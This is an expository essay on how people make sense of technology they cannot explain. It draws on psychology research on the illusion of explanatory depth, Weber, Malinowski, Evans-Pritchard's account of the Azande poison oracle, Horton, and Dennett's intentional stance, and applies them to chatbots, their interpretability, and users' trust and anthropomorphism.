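# How people make sense of powerful technology they cannot understand

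## Using what one does not understand

A device is opaque to people who can see what it does but not how it works. Even a simple device can be opaque. Many people who close a zipper every morning know that pulling the slider up joins the two rows of teeth, but could not explain that a Y-shaped channel inside the slider presses the rows together at an angle, so that each tooth hooks into the gap between two opposite teeth. Refrigerators, card payments and chatbots are also opaque to most of their users. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied what people come to believe about such technology, how they decide whether to trust it, and what they get wrong.

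People misjudge how much they understand. The Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in 2002, with a procedure that Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 items worked, including the zipper and the can opener. For four of the items, they wrote step-by-step causal explanations, answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

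The ratings fell. A later team, using data from two of the original studies, estimated the drop at 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Rozenblit and Keil also asked about national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, and people overrated their knowledge of these less, so general overconfidence and the humbling effect of any test do not fully explain the drop. The excess overconfidence is specific to causal mechanisms, and psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers have since found it in children, in experts, and in people's ratings of their own understanding of the consequences of policy proposals.

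Why this happens is less settled. The traditional account is that people know roughly what kind of thing a mechanism is and mistake this for being able to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points to an ambiguity in the question. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. People who can operate a device may therefore answer the easier question about how to use it and think they have shown that they understand its mechanism. This ambiguity cannot fully explain the overconfidence, because Gaviria and Corredor report that graduates overrate their understanding of the subject they studied but not of WiFi.

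People also overestimate their understanding of a topic more when they think others in their community understand it well, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that they count whatever a search engine or an AI could tell them as something they know. The evidence for social causes is mixed, though. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimate their understanding more on topics they feel they ought to know about, but in their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of events in national history, this pressure to know had no direct effect.

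The idea that people feel confident the answer is within reach appears earlier in social theory. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture at the University of Munich, Weber (1917) asked whether people in a scientific civilisation know more about the conditions of their lives than people in other societies do. He answered, "Hardly." Weber argued that a streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what makes the car move, "and he does not need to know," because he can count on how the car behaves and plan his day accordingly. In Weber's view, a member of what he called a "savage" society knows incomparably more about his own tools. He bet that even the economists in the hall would nearly all give different answers if asked why money buys sometimes more and sometimes less.

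Weber argued that the passenger, who does not know how the streetcar works, is set apart by the belief that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". The passenger assumes that no mysterious, incalculable forces move the streetcar and that calculation could in principle master everything. Weber called this condition disenchantment. People who live in it do not need magic to deal with what they do not understand, because they assume that somebody has the technical knowledge to understand it.

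Weber's passenger admits that he does not know but trusts that he could find out, while the participants in the Yale experiments thought they already knew. Neither feels that there is any mystery, and the difference hardly matters in daily life. But the passenger's trust is justified only if somebody has the knowledge, and whether anybody does depends on the device.

### Who holds the missing knowledge

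Streetcar passengers do not understand how the streetcar works, but a single engineer can explain the motor, the current and the brakes, and a curious passenger could learn it all from her in an afternoon or two. Experts also understand zippers and can openers, though the people who use them do not.

The knowledge behind a smartphone or an airliner exists, but no one person has all of it. The engineer who designs a phone's antenna could not design the chip, and neither of them could refine the metals. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that folk science is not feasible if it means that each individual has a worked-out theory of how the world's mechanisms operate, because lay understanding is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. Professional scientists' understanding may not be so different. Science succeeds anyway, on his account, because scientists learn to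 use what other people understand. Weber's belief therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which the passenger could learn any part of how the technology works but never the whole.

The remaining case is a device whose own makers cannot fully explain why it produced a particular output. The main example is the large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, whose outputs are hard to explain because of how developers make it.

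Developers start with a network that contains a vast number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a very large body of text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how, in pretraining, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training program looks up which token did come next and scores the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Next, in fine-tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and on reward signals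 derived from people's preferences between answers. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. After that, the weights stay fixed. When someone types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The product around the model adds standing instructions, search results, tools and safety filters.

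Nobody writes a rule for answering questions about, say, tenancy law. The makers know the training procedure and can read every weight, but they cannot explain, in terms a person can follow, why those weights turned this question into that answer. More than 100 experts produced the second International AI Safety Report, released in February 2026. It states that how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict ..." (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

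In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) objects to describing language models as black boxes, because being unable to look inside something differs from failing to understand what one sees there. A customer who only sends and receives text cannot look inside a model, but anyone who holds the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to a worm with 302 neurons, whose behaviour biologists still argue about even though they have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s.

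Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close the gap by looking inside a model for the computations that cause its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the remaining obstacles. Explanations are often incomplete. Most current methods for tracing a circuit, the set of connected parts responsible for some behaviour, account for only one token, while a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds. Even when researchers have confirmed that a mechanism causes a behaviour, they cannot always control that behaviour. The review describes these as open problems that researchers are working on, not as fundamental barriers.

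In the autumn of 2026, researchers disagreed about how far off a solution was. Part of the dispute concerned a single neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. The neuron fired for both the fronts of cars and animals' faces, which had suggested that the model packs concepts together arbitrarily, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) put it. Nick Cammarata, of the AI startup Goodfire, re-examined the neuron and concluded that it responded to a V shape that cars and cats share. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he took this as a sign that the apparent tangle inside neural networks follows a logic that researchers have been misreading. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center,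 estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. A neuron in an old image model is weak evidence about a current language model, so Hilton's side seems stronger for now, though his figure can only be a rough estimate.

A further worry is that people might extract what a network has learned and still not understand it. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably soon, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He thinks further tools could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried something similar with chess, having grandmasters study concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system, by solving board positions instead of reading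 explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the system's moves, though it is hard to judge how completely.

If Weber's passenger were using a chatbot, he would be wrong, at least for now, to suppose that somebody could tell him exactly why it gave a particular answer. He wouldn't discover his mistake by using it, because he does something and gets a result, just as he does with a phone or a zipper.

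### Terms for what people believe and do

Research on these questions comes from several disciplines, and their vocabularies overlap. The terms below recur throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The first meeting of a people with strangers and goods from a society unknown to them | Highland New Guineans meet Australian gold prospectors in the 1930s |
| Acculturation | The changes that follow when groups with different cultures stay in continuous first-hand contact | After a generation beside a mission station, a village sends its children to the mission's school |
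| Folk theory | An informal explanation that people form of how a thing works and use to guide what they do with it | A user thinks that a chatbot looks its answers up, and so types search terms |
| Mystification | Treating a device as magical, sacred or beyond explanation | A manager calls a forecasting program an oracle and stops asking what data it uses |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or consciousness to something that is not human | A user apologises to a chatbot for hurting its feelings |
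| Misattribution | Crediting an effect to the wrong cause, or a thing with a property it lacks | A user thinks that a model's weights have changed because of yesterday's chat, when the product saved notes and fed them back in |
| Practical adaptation | Learning by trial, imitation and track record to use a device well without knowing why it works | A cook finds the microwave setting that softens butter without melting it |
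| Reliance | Acting on what a system says or does, whatever one feels about it | A driver follows the satnav's route while complaining that it is wrong |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with how reliable a system is at the task in hand | A translator accepts a program's weather reports and checks its contracts, having found errors in the contracts |
| AI literacy | Knowledge of how AI systems work, measured by a test unless said to be self-rated | A student answers correctly that a model's weights stay fixed while it replies |

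Lin notes that the word "folk" describes the manner of explanation, and that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge. Some folk theories of AI overrate language models by describing them as emerging minds, while others underrate them as "just autocomplete". The autocomplete theory starts from a true feature of these models, that pretraining rewards predicting the next token, but treats it as an explanation of everything a finished product can do.

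People can also rely heavily on a technology they trust little, as the driver in the table does. Reliance is behavior that an observer can record, while trust is an attitude. A survey that asks people how much they trust AI may therefore be a poor measure of whether they follow its advice.

### Why first contact bears on the question

Weber assumed that people who lack the habit of calculation turn to magic, appealing to spirits when a modern passenger would check a timetable. He gives no observations in the passage to support this. Ethnographers, who live among a people and record their way of life, have collected observations that can test his assumption.

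In a first contact, people met steel tools, firearms or aircraft within a short time, in the hands of strangers whose language they did not speak. They could not ask an engineer how these things worked, and no schooling had taught them to assume that an engineer somewhere knew. Their reactions therefore show what people do without the reassurance that Weber described. Chatbot users lack part of that reassurance too, but the comparison has limits, because the makers of a steel axe understood how it worked. Ethnographers and historians have also followed some of these societies for decades after the first meeting, which nobody can yet do for chatbot users, because chatbots reached a mass public only at the end of 2022.

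The contact record has its own weakness, because much of it comes from the newcomers, who had reasons to enjoy being mistaken for gods. One of the four main views of how people respond to powerful technology they cannot understand is based on the suspicion that these accounts are biased.

- People take power that they cannot explain for magic, and regard the device or its owners with awe.
- People explain the device as a mind, with intentions that they can guess at and perhaps influence.
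- People put the device to use, learn from trial and track record what it will do, and leave the explanation alone.
- The mystery is largely the work of observers who wrote the awe into their accounts and of sellers who profit from it.

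## The view that unexplained power is taken for magic

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave this view its most quoted form in 1973, in his third law about prediction: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Taken literally, the law concerns only what an observer can tell apart. Weber's streetcar passenger could not tell by looking whether a motor or a spirit moved the car, but he did not believe a spirit did. To claim that people believe a technology is magic, one must explain when and why people turn to magic. Popular versions of the view often cite Melanesian cargo movements, which sought goods or autonomy through ritual, but anthropologists who watched people at ordinary work make a stronger case.

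### Magic where control runs out

The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski (1954), in *Magic, Science and Religion*, compared two ways of fishing that he had seen in the Trobriand Islands, off eastern New Guinea, during the First World War. In the villages on the inner lagoon, men poisoned the fish, an easy and safe method that always brought a good catch. On the open sea, fishermen risked their lives, and some catches depended on whether a shoal appeared. The islanders performed elaborate magic for the open-sea fishing and none for the lagoon fishing.

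Malinowski saw the same division in the gardens. When a fence broke or rain washed away the seed, the gardener mended the fence or planted again. He used magic against drought, blight and locusts, which no amount of work could prevent, and to bring the good luck that made some harvests better than his work alone would have. He would have smiled at the simplicity of anyone who suggested that he skip the weeding and rely on spells. Canoe builders could explain in mechanical terms why a wider outrigger makes a boat steadier but puts more strain on it. They also performed magic over the boat, because even a well-designed boat could be caught in a sudden gale.

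In Malinowski's account, magic serves "to bridge over the dangerous gaps" in important tasks. A person who badly wants something, and can do nothing more to get it, acts out the wish in words and gestures. This eases the tension, and the relief feels as if the words had worked. Tradition then turns such outbursts into fixed spells and rites, which let people carry on with confidence where their knowledge runs out.

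The fishing comparison is good evidence because the same people, with the same beliefs, used magic for open-sea fishing but not for the other kind, so a general tendency toward mystical thinking cannot explain the difference. Open-sea fishing is both more dangerous and less certain, so the comparison alone doesn't show which of the two matters. But gardening is fairly safe and also had plenty of magic, so uncertainty seems to be enough to prompt its use.

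That is a problem for the view as people usually state it. A fisherman can use poison without knowing how it kills fish. Trobriand Islanders used magic when results were unreliable, but not when a method worked every time, even if its mechanism was hidden. This evidence suggests that people will think magically about a device they don't understand when it fails unpredictably, and will take it for granted when it works.

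### Skill beyond the viewer's grasp

Alfred Gell's 1992 essay *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* also discusses the Trobriands, and ties magic to skill. Its example is the carved board on the prow of the canoes that islanders sail to other islands for the Kula, a ceremonial exchange of shell necklaces and arm-shells. The owners want the board to unsettle their exchange partners watching from the beach, so that the partners hand over better shells than they had intended.

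Gell thinks the board's effect depends on what the partner infers from it. Its bold circles and curves dazzle the eye a little, but Gell knows of no evidence that they directly disturb anyone's judgement. The partner sees a smooth, intricate object cut from the hard root of an ironwood tree with few tools, and he cannot work out how it was done. The explanation available to him is that the carver used superior carving magic. Since the canoe's owner can call on such a carver, the partner concludes that the owner must have strong magic too. If the partner then gives generously, everyone takes this as proof that the board worked.

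Gell thinks people everywhere respond to art in this way. A masterpiece confronts him with a technical process that, "since it transcends my understanding, I am forced to construe as magical". The artist's power can also pass to whoever commands the artist. A viewer who cannot see how Bernini carved his marble bust of Louis XIV feels the king's power more strongly.

Complete ignorance does not have this effect. When Gell was eleven, a matchstick model of Salisbury Cathedral impressed him far more than the cathedral did. He had used matches and glue, so he could tell how far the modeller's skill exceeded his own. Photographs rarely impress people who own cameras, because the camera seems to do the work. Anthropologists often found that where cameras were unfamiliar, people believed the photographer had occult powers. Chatbots are like the matchstick model, because most people who use them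 have struggled to write a letter.

Gell also rejects the idea that people turn to magic when their knowledge runs out. A gardener is uncertain because he knows his garden incompletely, but all technical work involves that kind of uncertainty. For Gell, magic is the ideal against which people measure technique, such as the same harvest without the labour, or the flying canoe of Kula myth, which makes real canoes look slow and dangerous. By that standard, a program that writes an essay in seconds can seem magical even to someone who knows it is a machine.

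Gell's examples show people admiring a skill they cannot reconstruct and deferring to whoever has it. They show literal belief in magic only where a tradition already offers magic as an explanation. The eleven-year-old put a penny in the collection box, but he didn't think the matches had been glued together by magic. The Trobriand carvers do have a literal theory of carving magic, and Gell notes that they are also literate and familiar with much modern technology.

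### The Azande poison oracle

The Azande of central Africa had such a tradition, and they relied on it in serious matters. E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and reported in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) that they blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, from a failed groundnut crop to an illness, unless incompetence, a broken taboo or a moral fault was clearly the cause. They knew about physical causes too. When a granary fell on people sitting in its shade, they knew that termites had eaten the posts, and they used witchcraft to explain why it fell while those people were there.

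To find out who was responsible, they could consult *benge*, a strychnine-like poison from the root of a creeper. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes it as the highest authority in Zande matters.

1. The men took fowls and poison to a place away from the houses, often the edge of a field, to keep the matter secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft.
2. An operator held a fowl's beak and poured in the poison.
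3. A questioner addressed the poison. If a certain man had bewitched his wife, he told it, it should kill the fowl, and if not, it should spare it.
4. They repeated the test on a second fowl with the terms reversed, so that this time survival meant guilt.
5. The verdict stood only if one fowl died and the other lived.

The reversal meant that a strong or weak batch of poison could not favour either verdict. Suppose the poison kills each fowl with probability *p*, whatever the question. The oracle finds the man guilty if the first fowl dies and the second lives, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). It clears him if the first lives and the second dies, which has the same probability. A strong or weak batch therefore only produced more void results. Unless the operator varied the dose between fowls, the two verdicts were equally likely, as if the Azande had tossed a fair coin.

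The poison oracle, *benge*, was often wrong, as a coin toss is, and the Azande noticed. They said that witchcraft had spoiled the poison, so they could reject a verdict and still trust the oracle. When they used a lesser oracle, in which termites gave the answer by eating, they might say that the termites had been hungry and had ignored the question. If a witchdoctor's cure failed, they might call that witchdoctor a fraud but still trust others. Evans-Pritchard, quoted in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), observed that the Azande took an error in one mystical notion as proof of another. Zeitlyn, in *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers*, mentions that Evans-Pritchard listed twenty-two reasons why the Azande did not see that their magic was futile.

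Anthropologists and philosophers have disagreed about why people accept such excuses. Robin Horton, who called them "secondary elaborations", thought that people with no alternative theory of the world would find it too unsettling to give up the one they had. Peter Winch objected to judging Zande beliefs by a scientist's idea of reality. Following Winch's advice, the 1970 essay argues that a failed test counts against a belief if one assumes that hidden laws work with mechanical regularity. The Dinka, who live in what is now South Sudan, say that Divinity may refuse a particular sacrifice, so for them one failed sacrifice is weak evidence that Divinity does not exist.

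### Chatbots as oracles

In *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that chatbots draw on the same source of authority as oracles. They begin with methods of divination that use chance. In the Ram Shalaka oracle, which uses a sixteenth-century Hindu scripture, a person puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting rule leads to a verse that is meant to answer the person's question. Some Christians open the Bible at random for the same purpose. The answer seems disinterested because no person chose it. It also seems to come from beyond human limits, because nobody can trace its source or explain how the chance event connects with the question.

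Keane and Tewari think people grant chatbots authority partly because chatbots are opaque even to their designers. An earlier interview, the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023), contrasted chatbots with search engines. A search engine returns a list of sources, which suggests that there may be more than one answer. The chatbots of 2023 gave a single answer without showing where it came from, and people who find life bewildering are drawn to whatever promises to make it simpler. Chatbots that attach search results to their answers have since weakened this contrast.

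Opacity cannot explain why people trust one oracle more than another that works in the same way. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, the Zande could appeal any verdict, ultimately to the king's oracle, which used the same poison and technique. It was as opaque as a villager's oracle but carried more authority because it had the king's backing. Zeitlyn found something similar among the Mambila of Cameroon, who put questions to a spider. The diviner covers its burrow with a pot and reads the answer from how the spider has moved some marked leaves. Most married men know how to do this, but they take serious problems to acknowledged experts.

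In 1962, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel published an experiment that further separates the possible causes. Students asked an adviser yes-or-no questions about their own lives over an intercom. The adviser read every student the same random sequence of answers, fixed in advance. One student asked whether he should keep dating a girl his family disapproved of, and the adviser said no. The student reflected that an outsider might see things he could not. When answers contradicted each other, students decided that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, or that they had worded the question badly.

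This adviser gave one-word answers and had no record of success, so authority requires neither fluency nor a track record. The students did believe that someone who understood their problems was answering, and those who came to suspect that the answers meant nothing did not want to continue. Opacity mattered because it hid the randomness, but the authority came from the supposed adviser. In divination people can see the element of chance, and they trust it because they think something beyond chance guides it. Keane and Tewari are probably right that opacity helps, but in both cases people must first believe there is a knowledgeable source to consult.

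People can acquire that belief from past successes. Malinowski observed that one gain outweighs several losses in memory, and that magicians tended to be able, energetic people whose real successes made their magic look good. Chatbots have real successes too. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, describes programmers who used ChatGPT in 2023 to help translate code from one programming language to another, consulting it much as they would a senior colleague. The blog compares this to mechanical divination, which always produces an answer if the diviner performs it correctly. But programmers can test the code by running it, whereas a Zande had no independent way to check whether his neighbour had bewitched him.

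A chatbot's track record can therefore explain much of its authority on code without any appeal to mystery. Opacity is a more plausible explanation where nobody can check the answer, as when someone asks what her suffering means. A reputation earned on checkable questions may carry over to these, helped by the fluency of the reply. Users can also excuse a poor answer more easily when they can't check it. A user who blames a badly worded prompt is sometimes right, since wording does change the output, but she has no way to find out when the question is about the meaning of life. Researchers have found that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical. This fits the argument from opacity but does not show that they defer to AI more.

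### Asking for advice and worshipping

Many people bring personal and moral questions to AI systems. In 2021, Ask Delphi, a website that gave moral judgements, received three million queries within a few weeks. Its designers, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, did not intend it as a moral authority and worried that users would treat it as one. Keane and Tewari cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 49% of messages sought information or advice. Pew Research Center reported in 2026 that about one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) puts the figure at one in five for adults under 30.

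None of these figures measures religious use. Fortune ran a headline saying that one in ten Americans were "reviving the pagan practice of prophecy", but the number comes from Pew and can include people who tell a chatbot about a bad week without treating it as a prophet.

Some people use AI for explicitly religious purposes, though the evidence is mostly individual cases. *Deus ex machina* (Keane and Shapiro, 2023) describes a website where visitors question an artificial Jesus, several chatbots that speak as Krishna, and a church in Nuremberg where ChatGPT, shown as a bearded man, told worshippers not to fear death. The founder of GitaGPT, which bases its guidance on the Bhagavad Gita, calls it a spiritual companion. *How tarot readers are using AI* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that tarot readers have begun to use AI to interpret their cards. Their readings combine the chance of a shuffled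 deck with the program's fluent interpretation, two features that the argument about chatbot authority is meant to separate.

In most of these cases the sacred element comes from an older tradition. A Hindu who questions a Krishna chatbot already believes in Krishna, and may regard the program as no more divine than a printed Gita. Other users seem to treat the system itself as an authority. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, cites a 2026 study by Anthropic in which some users gave its chatbot Claude the kind of authority people usually reserve for pastors and therapists.

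People give pastors and therapists a great deal of authority without worshipping them. Someone who seeks advice wants an answer and may ignore it, whereas worship is devotion to the thing itself, usually with rites and obligations, and often in company. Shipley points out that AI has no creed or congregation, and that most users do not regard using it as a religious experience. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because scholars of new religions also look at how a movement creates authority, meaning and belonging. He compares chatbots to charismatic leaders who win followers one at a time by seeming to understand each personally. In this comparison, devotion comes from the attention a user receives, so the comparison would hold even if the user knew exactly how the program worked.

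The best-known attempt at literal worship is Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in the 2010s to bring about a godhead based on AI. The church anticipated a superintelligence that nobody had yet built. Levandowski was an expert, and AI's expected power seems to have motivated him more than any mystery about how existing machines worked.

Religious language about AI is more common than worship of it. In "Blessed by the algorithm" (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied tweets that used that phrase. People wrote it when a social media feed showed them something they liked, when one of their posts spread widely, or when a gig-work app offered them good jobs. Singler sees the tweets as a sign that religious ways of thinking about AI persist, contrary to the idea that technical progress drives religion out. Many of the tweets read like jokes, and it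 is impossible to tell from the text alone how seriously people meant them. Still, the occasions resemble the ones Malinowski described. Gig workers know that a company runs the algorithm, but they can't predict or control which jobs it will send them, just as Trobriand fishermen on the open sea couldn't predict or control their catch.

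## The view that people explain it as a mind

People also deal with unpredictable machines by treating them as if they had minds. Luczak, Roetting and Schmidt found in 2003 that 79% of people scolded their computers when the machines did not do what they wanted, and 73% cursed them. Scolding a computer makes sense only if it could have known better, but few of these people can have expected it to answer. Their behaviour may show how they explain a machine they don't understand, or it may be only a habit of speech. To tell which, we need to know what people gain by explaining a machine as a mind, and whether they mean it literally.

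### Spirits and particles

Horton was an English-born anthropologist who settled among the Kalabari of the Niger Delta. In *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967), he argued that people who explain events by spirits are doing much the same thing as physicists who explain them by particles.

A physicist might explain why a sealed tin bursts when heated by saying that the air inside consists of invisible molecules, which move faster as they heat up and hit the walls harder. In one of Horton's cases, the relatives of a man with a persistent illness call a diviner, who says that the patient has behaved badly towards his kinsmen and angered an ancestor, and prescribes offerings to the ancestor and reconciliation with the kinsmen. Both explanations link two observable things (heat and a burst tin, a family quarrel and an illness) through something nobody can see, and both tell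 people what to do next. For Horton, as quoted by Keita (2007) in *Horton Revisited*, a theory shows that "a limited number of kinds of entity or process" lies behind varied experience, and both gods and atoms can be such entities.

Horton thought many anthropologists had missed the likeness because the idiom was unfamiliar to them. In the first part of his essay, he compared them to a consul on the island of Fernando Po who heard a language very unlike his own and thought it was not a language.

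Horton argued that some theories contain persons and others contain things because people model what puzzles them on whatever they already find most orderly. In the African villages he had in mind, people knew what to expect of their relatives and neighbours, while the bush was wild and alarming, so they explained nature through persons. In an industrial city, people deal with strangers and move between home and work, where different rules apply, but a machine behaves the same way in every factory. City people therefore explain nature through things. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, pictured a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls.

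The contrast is too sharp. Village potters, farmers and hunters also relied on the regular behaviour of clay, soil and spears. Pots sometimes break without warning, but people are hardly more predictable. Something besides orderliness must lead people to explain events in terms of persons, and the kind of question they ask probably matters. The Azande accepted that termites made a granary fall, but thought only someone's ill will could explain why it fell on those particular people.

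Keita, of the University of the Gambia, has a different objection. He accepts that magic, like science, aims at explanation, prediction and control. But he sees religion mainly as a way of communicating with dead relatives and with gods whom people imagine in human form, and someone who speaks to her grandmother's spirit need not be trying to predict anything. Horton's account better fits the diviner, whom the relatives called in to find a cause and a cure, while Keita's better fits much of worship. People may therefore treat something unseen as a person either to make sense of events or to have a relationship with it, and both reasons reappear in the research on machines.

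Horton thought that people cling to such theories because they know of no others, and he called their societies "closed". When a missionary told an Ijo man to throw away his old gods, the man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree and then let go. Critics replied that precolonial Africans traded, fought and migrated, and knew that other peoples held different beliefs. The Yoruba, for instance, knew of Islam before they knew of England. Horton later dropped the word "closed" and described traditional systems as accommodating, because they could absorb new experiences without collapsing. On this account, people can fit an unfamiliar machine into a theory about persons even if they know of other theories.

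### Predicting a chess program

The Kalabari and the Ijo meant their explanations literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett showed that treating a thing as a mind can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe it has one. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's moves.

Suppose a chess player has left her queen where the program's bishop can take it without losing anything in return, and she wants to know what the program will do.

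1. From the physical stance, she would trace the electric currents through the machine until it printed a move. This would work in principle, but it would take far too long.
2. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions step by step, assuming that every part works as its designers intended. She would need the code and a great deal of patience.
3. From the intentional stance, she asks what the most rational move would be, given the program's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information (where the pieces stand). She concludes at once that it will take the queen.

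Suppose the queen is bait, and taking it lets the player force checkmate four moves later. If the program searches far enough ahead to find the trap, it is rational for it to leave the queen alone, but if it searches only three moves ahead, taking the queen is rational given what it has calculated. To predict which it will do, the player has to learn something about the program's design, from the manual or from earlier games. If the power supply is failing, she needs the physical stance to predict what will happen.

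Dennett claimed that a person can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really had them. Calling them "belief-analogues", he argued, would change none of the predictions. Adopting the intentional stance is a practical decision, and a player may refuse to adopt it toward the computer, he wrote, "and accept its checkmates". His argument was about opaque machines from the start, because the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

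The intentional stance is a good way to predict a system's behavior when there is reason to think the system is well designed for some goal and working through its mechanism is impractical. It can lead to errors in two ways.

One error is to mistake the technology's goal or the information it has. Failed predictions should expose the mistake, but people are slow to blame the assumption of rationality. Dennett observed that when a person acts unexpectedly, others suppose that he did not hear or did not know something before they doubt that he is rational. A chatbot user can likewise decide after every bad answer that the program misunderstood her. Like the Zande explanations for a failed oracle, these excuses can protect a poor theory for a long time.

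People can also ascribe more to a system than the prediction needs. Dennett defended what he called "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", which credits a system with rationality and some form of perception and action, but not with human pleasures or foibles. The chess player who expects the program to take her queen stays within that limit. If she also expects it to go easy on her because she is a beginner, she is crediting it with kindness, which nothing about a program that plays to win supports.

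Both errors are easier to make with a chatbot than with a chess program, because the chatbot's goal is harder to state. A user who assumes that it aims to tell the truth will predict many of its answers correctly, but her predictions will be wrong when the true answer differs from the kind of answer that fine-tuning rewarded.

### When gadgets seem to have minds

Dennett explained when it is sensible to treat a thing as a mind, and psychologists have asked when people actually do so. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how much a person anthropomorphizes.

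The first is the knowledge that comes to mind, which they call elicited agent knowledge. People know more about themselves and other humans than about almost anything else, and they apply this knowledge to whatever resembles a human. Eyes or a voice can be enough to make them do this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Young children anthropomorphize a great deal, but less as they learn about other kinds of things.

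The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Waytz's later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, links this to David Hume's 1757 claim that people who are ignorant of causes and anxious about the future come to believe in invisible powers with thoughts and feelings. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company. Lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in pets and gadgets, and people made to feel lonely in experiments described their pets as more humanlike. The second factor resembles Horton's reason for believing in spirits, and the third resembles Keita's.

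By 2007, psychologists had some evidence for the first and third factors but little for the second. In one earlier study, people saw more human traits in an unpredictable dog than in a predictable one, but the two dogs may also have differed in many other ways. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) ran a series of studies to test the second factor properly.

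They first asked students about their own computers. One group of 49 marked on a line how often their computer gave trouble and how far it appeared to have "a mind of its own". A second group of 63 also rated how often their computer gave trouble, and whether it behaved as if it had beliefs and desires. Students whose computers malfunctioned more tended to give higher ratings for a mind (a correlation of 0.52) and for beliefs and desires (0.34). These correlations can't show cause, because students who knew little about computers, for instance, might both run into more trouble and be more likely to see a mind in them.

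In the second study, the researchers therefore kept the gadgets the same and changed the descriptions. Thirty-two people read about 30 robotic gadgets, among them Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky would do one or the other. One group read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the rest, and a second group read the reverse. Everyone rated each gadget from 1 to 7 and was told to take the questions literally.

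| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Predictable gadgets | Unpredictable gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| How far the person could control it | 5.11 | 2.85 |
| Mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Attractive, efficient and strong | 3.33 | 2.87 |

People rated the unpredictable gadgets as having more of a mind, although they liked them less, so the higher rating did not just reflect general approval. But the difference was a third of a point, and both averages were near the bottom of the scale. Most people largely denied that a gadget such as an alarm clock had a mind, even when they could not predict what it would do.

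Another problem is that the descriptions differ in who chooses what Clocky does. The owner chooses in the predictable version, but nobody does in the unpredictable version, which makes it sound as if the clock chooses. In everyday English, a machine with "a mind of its own" is one that doesn't do what its owner wants. The rating also covered consciousness and emotions, and participants were told to answer literally, so the idiom may explain part of the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it.

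The researchers considered another explanation, that unpredictability simply reminds people of human beings. They asked another 39 people which was more typical of a human, predictable movement or movement that could go one of two ways at random. Twenty-four, or 62%, chose predictable movement. That result also lends some support to Horton, who thought that people explain disorderly things through persons because they find persons orderly. He supposed that this was no longer true in industrial societies, but the people asked were members of an American university.

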